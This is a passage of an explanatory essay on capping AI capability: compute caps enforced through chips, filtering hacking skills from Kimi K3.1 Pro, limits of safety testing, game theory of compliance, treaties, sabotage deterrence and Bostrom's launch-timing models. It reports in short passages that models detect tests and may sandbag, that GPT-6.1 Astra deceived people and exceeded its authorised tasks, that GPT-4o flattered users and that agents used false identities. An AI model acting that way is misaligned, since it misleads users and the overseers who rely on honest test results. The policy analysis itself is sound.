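Aguirre's caps apply to computation, which is easier to measure than knowledge or skill. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Aguirre would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed of any system to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Developers would have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

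An auditor would find the total by working backwards from an output and adding every computation that could have changed it, including preparing the data, training the model, fine-tuning it later and producing the output itself. If one AI learned from another's answers, the other AI's training counts as well. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 10<sup>25</sup>. The small model counts as at least 6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the developer cannot avoid the cap by copying a large model's ability into a small one.

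The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material, and it leaves out trial models that people discarded. Companies would have a reason to describe small edits as significant.

Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. Each specialised AI chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, similar to the security features in a modern phone. A supervisor, by default the company that sells the chips, could license a certain amount of computation at a time. If it withheld the next licence, the model would stop. The supervisor could also restrict which other chips each chip may connect to. This would limit the size of a cluster, and so the training of large models, which requires very fast connections between a great many chips. The supervisor could also check a chip's location, since no signal travels faster than light. If a signed reply arrives within a thousandth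 of a second of the request, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

Only ASML makes the machines that etch these chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so regulators would have few companies to deal with. Hendrycks and colleagues want location checks on chips to keep them away from terrorists. They consider adding this feature a well-defined technical problem, and expect more trouble with enforcing export controls and verifying that owners have scrapped old chips.

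### How a fixed cap erodes

A compute cap gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

effective training allowed = original cap × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, *g* is 2, and after three years the cap allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much effective training. A developer who stays within 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP can then build what would have taken 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start. To keep the cap as strict as it was, regulators would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

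| Computation needed for the same result | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Falls by a factor of 2.5 each year | 2.5 times | 16 times | 98 times |

The second row uses a rate that Aguirre cites for image recognition. He concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI improved as quickly. Some recent progress has been about that fast. Moonshot said that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

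Hardware is getting cheaper too. Aguirre cites an estimate that the price of the same performance falls about 30% each year, to about a third after three years. More people could then afford enough chips to reach the cap, so regulators would have more owners to watch. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, but models that developers had trained legally under the old cap would still exist.

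Capability also depends on how long a model can work on a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model did better on simulated cyberattacks the more tokens (short chunks of text) it could process, and that it was still improving at 100 million. A cap on training alone would not limit how many tokens a model processes. Aguirre's total of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP also counts the computation used to produce an answer, but it is generous. A model that took half of it to train could use the other half on one answer, which would take 58 days at the maximum permitted speed.

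His rule also partly covers many copies working together. If a thousand agents contribute to one result, the rule adds up all their computation and applies the speed limit to the whole connected system. Aguirre roughly estimates that this limit is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If one copy of a model needed ten chips, 10,000 copies could legally work together, ten times as many as in the larger team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But separate groups would each get their own allowance.

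The caps on computation are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre accepts that they are a crude way to limit anything less. Computation is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. AlphaFold needed a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation, so a specialised program for designing viruses could be dangerous and still fall far below any cap meant for superintelligence.

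### Removing one skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer could instead try to cap only the dangerous skills of a general model. Moonshot AI published a rare before-and-after test of this in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is *open-weight*, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the training that comes after a model has learned from its main body of text.

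The model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

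| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the 9.5 points the model lost were only about a sixth of the 57.2 points by which it would otherwise have outscored K3.

The likely reason is that hacking draws on skills Moonshot wanted to keep. Exploiting a flaw and fixing a bug both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and trying things until something works. To hold K3.1 Pro at K3's level of hacking, Moonshot would probably have had to give up much of its progress in programming. Knowledge about particular viruses may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, which could explain why filtering worked better there. Bengio and colleagues say researchers do not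 yet know which abilities filtering can remove.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a modest goal that it seems to have achieved. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic has more capable models. But K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level, and anyone who downloads it can try to teach it the missing material.

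### What tests can miss

The Kimi results also show why a test before release may be a poor predictor of what people will later do with a model. In July, K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A regulator who judged it by its hacking score might have considered it safe to publish. Three months later, Moonshot had more than doubled that score by training the same base model further. K3's weights were already public, so another developer with enough computing power could have tried the same.

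Closed models also change quickly. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in 3 of 10 attempts, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed an attack that no model had completed before. AISI published this result about a month after the first version launched. Even an unchanged model can become more capable when given better tools, a longer memory or other agents to work with.

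A model may be capable of a harmful act even if testers never see it succeed. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack on 0.5% of independent attempts. If testers try 100 times, the chance that they see no success is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests did not reveal how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, and it then encouraged some of them in unhealthy behaviour.

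Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well it was aligned. A model might hide dangerous skills by deliberately doing badly on a test of them, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a cap depended on test scores, developers would have a motive to allow sandbagging.

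Tests can also overstate ability. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. A cap based on such tests might forbid systems that pose little danger in practice.

A model's skills improve at different rates, a difficulty that better tests would not remove. The Singapore Consensus defines superintelligence as AI that can do *any* intellectual work far beyond the human level. On that definition, a system would not be superintelligent if it surpassed every expert in biology, hacking and persuasion but could not design a decent chart. A rule based on average ability has a similar gap, because poor scores in harmless subjects would offset high scores in dangerous ones.

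Aguirre's tiers of regulation have this problem. Before training a system, a developer would only have to register it if it is strong on two of his three axes, but would need a national authority to approve a safety plan if it is strong on all three. He calls a general model's intelligence "strong" if it matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. The leading models of late 2026 outperform nearly everyone at mathematics but still fail Epoch's tests of ordinary office work, so two honest regulators could put the same model in different tiers.

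### Thresholds for particular abilities

Regulators can set limits on specific dangerous abilities instead of intelligence in general. A threshold might apply when a model can give substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. It would cover a narrow virus-design program as well as a general chatbot. Unlike a compute cap, it would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it is based on what a system can do rather than how much compute was used to build it.

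Testers can measure such help with an *uplift study*, in which one group attempts a task with the AI and another attempts it without. If 5% of novices completed a laboratory procedure unaided and 20% did so with the AI, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Because the real procedure would be dangerous, the study would have to use a harmless substitute, and someone would still have to judge how well the result applied to the real procedure.

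AI companies already use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, and several now say that their tests cannot rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A threshold that applies whenever developers cannot rule out a dangerous ability is sensible, because an inconclusive test then leads to more caution. However, developers may have to restrict some harmless models. Governments are also beginning to write rules about specific abilities. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with restrictions on AI tools that find security flaws.

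A list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody thought of. It should probably include the ability to automate AI research, since Christiano expects that to lead to superintelligence within months. Several agents working together may exceed a threshold that none of them exceeds alone. Thresholds are also easy to change, and Bengio and colleagues note that some companies have revised their safety rules after a model crossed one. A compute cap is cruder, but an auditor can check it without relying on a test the model might detect. Governments could use both, though whether rival companies and states would obey either is a separate problem.

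### Choosing narrow tools where they will do

Many organisations could avoid part of the measurement problem by not using a general model. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues for this in policing. It recommends "technological parsimony", meaning preferring a narrow tool where one is viable, and calls for police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

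Their argument is about what people can test. A face-matching program has one job, and each answer is either right or wrong. Its makers can calculate how often it errs for each ethnic group and adjust the training data if one group fares worse. Different police forces can use the same findings because the program does the same job everywhere.

Suppose an officer asks a general model to summarise a witness statement. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and one in which every sentence is true could still mislead by leaving out an important doubt. Without an agreed standard for marking such summaries, nobody can give a meaningful error rate. Good results with witness statements would also be weak evidence of how the model handles a report of child abuse.

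Relins and Birks warn that a specialised product built on a general model only looks narrow, because the model underneath keeps its open-ended abilities and its biases. Buyers would therefore have to ask which model a product is built on as well as what the product does.

Narrow tools are expensive to build because each one needs carefully labelled examples and specialist engineers, whereas anyone who can write an instruction can give a general model a new task. Relins and Birks see some benefit in that expense, because it kept the number of systems low enough for auditors to keep up. They also acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, where some have treated racial groups unequally. Outsiders could demonstrate this unequal treatment because they could count the tools' answers.

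The policing argument is mostly about mistakes and unfairness, so it applies only partly to catastrophic risks. Testers can confirm that a face-matching program only matches faces, a kind of limit that nobody can yet verify in a general model. But people can still misuse a tool that has a low error rate.

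## Would competing companies and states keep to the limit?

Even a well-defined, measurable limit will fail if developers gain by breaking it, and they have a lot to gain. Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour, and that governments privately compare AGI with nuclear weapons. But if a system escaped control, everyone would be harmed, so whoever exceeds the limit gets most of the advantage and bears only part of the risk.

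### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to keep to a capability cap. If both keep to it, each earns 10 from its capped systems. If only one exceeds it, that developer earns 20, while its rival loses customers and earns 4. If both exceed it, neither gains an advantage and each earns 12. Each breach also adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer 100, so every breach lowers each developer's expected earnings by 5.

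| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | A 10, B 10 | A −1, B 15 |
| A exceeds the cap | A 15, B −1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 15 by exceeding it and 10 by complying. If B exceeds it, A gets 2 by exceeding it too and −1 by complying. A therefore does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both exceed it and get 2 each, when they could have had 10 each by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

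The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how dangerous a breach is. If each breach carried a 20% chance of disaster, a developer that exceeded the cap alone would expect 20 − 20 = 0, and both would keep to it without enforcement. In this example, developers who put the risk above 10% have no reason to break the cap. But people disagree about the risk, so nine developers out of ten might hold back while the tenth puts the chance of disaster at 2% and goes ahead.

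Companies and states that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one another for cheating, but that works badly here if one breach gives the cheater a permanent lead. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz argues that once AI can do nearly everything better than people, those who rely on it more will reliably outcompete those who rely on it less. This extends Gwern's claim that agents outcompete tools. If Mowshowitz's argument is right, a country that kept to the limit could fall behind permanently without anyone attacking it.

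### How detection and penalties change the choice

Suppose inspectors detect a breach with probability *d* and impose a penalty *F*. A developer that exceeds the cap alone expects 15 − *dF*, compared with 10 if it keeps to the cap, so it keeps to the cap if *dF* is more than 5. The same penalty also deters a developer whose rival has already exceeded the cap, since it would gain only 3 by doing the same.

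A smaller penalty is enough if inspectors catch the breach in time to stop the project. The developer then earns 10 minus the penalty, so the penalty only has to exceed 5 × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if inspectors find out afterwards | Penalty needed if they stop the project in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 0.6 |

To deter a developer that has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be nine or ten times what the developer hopes to gain, which may be more than a company could pay or one state could impose on another. A small penalty is enough if the chance is 90% and enforcers act quickly. Supporters of a cap therefore have more to gain from better and earlier inspection than from harsher punishments.

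### Using permitted AI to build forbidden AI

Early detection gets harder if developers can use systems permitted under a cap to research forbidden ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

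According to figures OpenAI published in November, coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise may come from better delegation.

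The agents have also begun to contribute ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself.

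METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate has a wide margin of error, from 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers to speed up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the report gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. Competition thus gives companies a reason to hide facts that an inspector would need.

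Faster research would leave less time to respond once a breach is detected. Suppose a developer needs two years of secret research to get from the cap to superintelligence, and inspectors need one year to notice. If permitted AI doubles the pace of research, the developer finishes in one year, just as the inspectors find out.

The acceleration may not continue. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of AI that improves itself, and OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate and the supply of computing power to become the main obstacles. Even so, a cap that covered automated AI research would forbid something OpenAI has publicly set a date for achieving.

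### Liability and national bans

Aguirre wants governments to close what he calls the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Besides compute caps and tiers of regulation, he proposes *strict liability* for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to pay for any harm such a system did, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would be exempt from this rule (a "safe harbour"). The exemption would make those systems cheaper to build without forbidding anything.

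Liability works only if courts can trace the harm to a developer and the developer can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage would go bankrupt after paying a twentieth of it. Liability should therefore deter moderate harms better than the catastrophes that worry Aguirre most, and he relies on hard caps to prevent those. He says his plan mainly lacks political will.

To build political will for a limit, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement is only a few lines long and leaves open who would enforce the ban, how they would recognise a forbidden project and who would decide that scientists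 agree.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators.

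The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. This follows the advice to set thresholds for particular abilities, but the thresholds are very low. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has force, because Claude agents have used false identities and several companies cannot rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Read literally, the clause might forbid many of the bounded systems that supporters of a cap want to keep. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

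Casar also acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In the two-developer game, a national law restrains one developer and leaves the other free to exceed the cap. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

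### A treaty or a threat of sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI.

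That cap is a thousandth of Aguirre's and would rule out training a new model on the scale of GPT-4. The low figure leaves a wide margin for algorithms to improve. If the computation needed for a given result halves each year, developers would need about ten years to do with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what now takes 10<sup>27</sup>. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, so that algorithms improve more slowly.

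The ban on research would be the hardest part to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a few researchers can work out a better training method in an ordinary office. The treaty would need whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. It would also need both leading powers to join, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

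Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can stop states from seeking military dominance through AI, and rely instead on deterrence, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps at first by secretly corrupting a training run, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. Each state would expect this and so would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

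In the game, a threat of sabotage works like an inspector who stops the breach in time. It requires no treaty or court, but each side must find its rival's project early and know when it has become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing the cyberattack a well-defined technical task, but they describe setting the thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rivals as "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. They also recommend agreeing in advance on the steps by which a conflict would escalate, opening data centres to outside scrutiny and building them far from cities.

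MAIM could provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that believes, perhaps wrongly, that its rival is months from superintelligence has a reason to strike first. Automated research adds to the danger by giving leaders less time to check whether that belief is right. MAIM also doesn't hold AI at any particular level. Two rivals that advance at the same speed might see no bid for dominance to punish, and reach superintelligence together.

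### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI dropped a planned release on safety grounds in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

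This shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks for a successor. The company had also rejected a model for behaving badly, not for being too capable. Under a capability cap, it would have to hold back a well-behaved model, perhaps for years.

In July, after its agents' break-ins, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September report, the share of processors working on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but use by other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. A cap on the strongest models might similarly redirect chips to bounded systems, as its supporters hope, but it might also redirect them to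 experiments that make the next forbidden model easier to build.

Some company leaders asked for a general slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules. He published his appeal the same weekend that OpenAI reported how it was speeding up its research. In September, Amodei also called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. People in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, because each would prefer that everyone stopped but none wants to stop alone.

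If the companies agreed to stop, they might break the law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers would then pay more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

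Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, and a company can still slow down on its own. The suit mainly discourages rivals from promising one another that they will all stop, which is the step that would help most. A law that set the same cap for everyone would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

Any limit that only the leaders kept would also have to allow for developers close behind them. In AISI's tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic released it. If the American leaders stopped and the others continued at the same pace, anyone might be able to download a model at the leaders' level within half a year or so. Followers would slow down too if they depend on copying the leaders' methods or learning from their models' answers, though nobody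 knows by how much. A five-month lead gives the leaders time for a delay like OpenAI's without an open-weight model overtaking them. They have less room to delay without falling behind each other, because the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level.

### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to cap AI capability. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and in the same week said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries were holding their first dialogue on AI at the time.

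Xi Jinping's visit to Washington led to a regular U.S.-China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the agreement, which uses only "AI". As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

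Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The clearest commitment concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

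That limits autonomy, one of Aguirre's three axes, and suggests that rivals can agree on a limit when both fear the same accident. But it restricts only how armies use AI and doesn't cap how capable AI may become. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, since a launch order that a person approved may look the same as one that a machine issued alone.

The two governments are still competing. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, and says American companies must keep their lead. A long lead makes it less risky for the United States to slow down first, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that a cap would keep it in second place.

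Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would begin to provide the chance of detection that the game requires, but the two governments have not announced any so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

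## Is it worth waiting, and for how long?

If companies and governments held AI below superintelligence, about 170,000 people would still die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Supporters of a cap have to weigh the lives lost by waiting against the danger of going ahead.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to compare the two. Nick Bostrom, who has spent much of his career warning about superintelligence, likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, and gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if everyone died. He leaves those generations for later work, along with "arcane" questions such as whether digital minds matter morally.

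### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

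(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeats the calculation for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the average life, and the highest risk worth taking falls to 33%.

One reader objected that the paper seems to offer only two choices, although AI short of superintelligence could also bring large benefits. We can add this bounded AI to the model as a third option, using invented numbers. Suppose it doubled the average remaining lifetime from 40 years to 80, and the world never developed AI any further. Superintelligence would then have to offer more than 80 years to be the better option.

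| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is 40 years | Highest risk worth taking if bounded AI gives 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 94% |
| 140 | 71% | 43% |
| 60 | 33% | None, because bounded AI is better |

Doubling everyone's remaining life hardly matters if superintelligence offers 1,400 years of life, but it matters a lot if it offers only 140. Someone who thinks slow trials and missing data would hold back even a superintelligence should therefore accept much less risk than Bostrom's headline figure suggests.

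### When another year of waiting pays

People could also launch superintelligence later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. Each year of waiting makes a successful launch more likely, but some people die before it. To a close approximation, delay helps people now alive while

yearly fall in risk / chance of success > yearly death rate

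If the risk is 20%, the chance of success is 80%, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls by more than 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 percentage points a year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it removes about 2 points in the first year and less after that. Waiting soon stops being worthwhile, and Bostrom's exact formula gives an optimal delay of only 8.1 months.

At the same rate of progress, a risk of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years and a risk of 5% justifies no wait. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk very little. If safety research makes no progress, launching at once is best in the model even when the risk is 95%.

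Bounded AI could reduce deaths during the wait. If it halved the death rate to 1.25%, which corresponds to the 80 years in the illustration, the risk would have to fall by only 1 point a year to justify waiting. Putting the lower death rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from 8 months to about six and a half years, by which time the risk is down to 10%. So bounded AI changes the answer far more as a way to wait than as a permanent substitute, where it made little difference. But this calculation assumes that the death rate falls immediately, which the slow pace of drug trials makes unlikely.

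Bostrom uses a death rate of one person in 40 each year, which is too high for short waits. The average person may have 40 years left, but most deaths come late in life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a short delay is worthwhile at 20% risk if the risk falls by just 0.6 percentage points a year. The correction matters less for a wait of several decades, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

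The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk from launching now is 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year gains from a delay only if that risk is falling by 8 percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

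### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have an AGI that is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 20% would drop to about 14% in under four months and to about 10.5% after another year. Progress then slows so much that the best choice in the model is to launch after a pause of 1.3 years.

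He advises developers to reach AGI quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally take ten years and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy under the model would be to skip the ten years if possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

This advice works only if developers can stop in time. If AI that automates research can lead to superintelligence within months, as Christiano expects, they may have very little time between reaching AGI and losing control of what it builds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) also points out that a late pause cannot undo risks already taken. It separates *state* hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from *step* hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one.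 A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues every month.

Gan's simulation uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which it expects to take 18 months. In the simulation, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the same path, but later. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety research.

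The plan is meant to keep the chance of catastrophe near or below 1% a month and the delay within a year. If safety research is only just productive enough to meet both limits, the overall chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it is as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, seven and a half months of safety research are enough, and customers lose only 4.1%. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator who promised to limit both risk and delay might be unable to keep both promises.

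### If the death rate changes during the wait

Bostrom calculates what happens if AI changes the death rate before superintelligence arrives. He thinks AI close to AGI is more likely to raise the rate sharply than to lower it. New medicines have to pass trials and then reach billions of people, while new bioweapons or a war over AI could kill people sooner. The table shows how long *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends pausing under the windfall scenario if AGI is available now.

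| Risk at the start of the pause | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |

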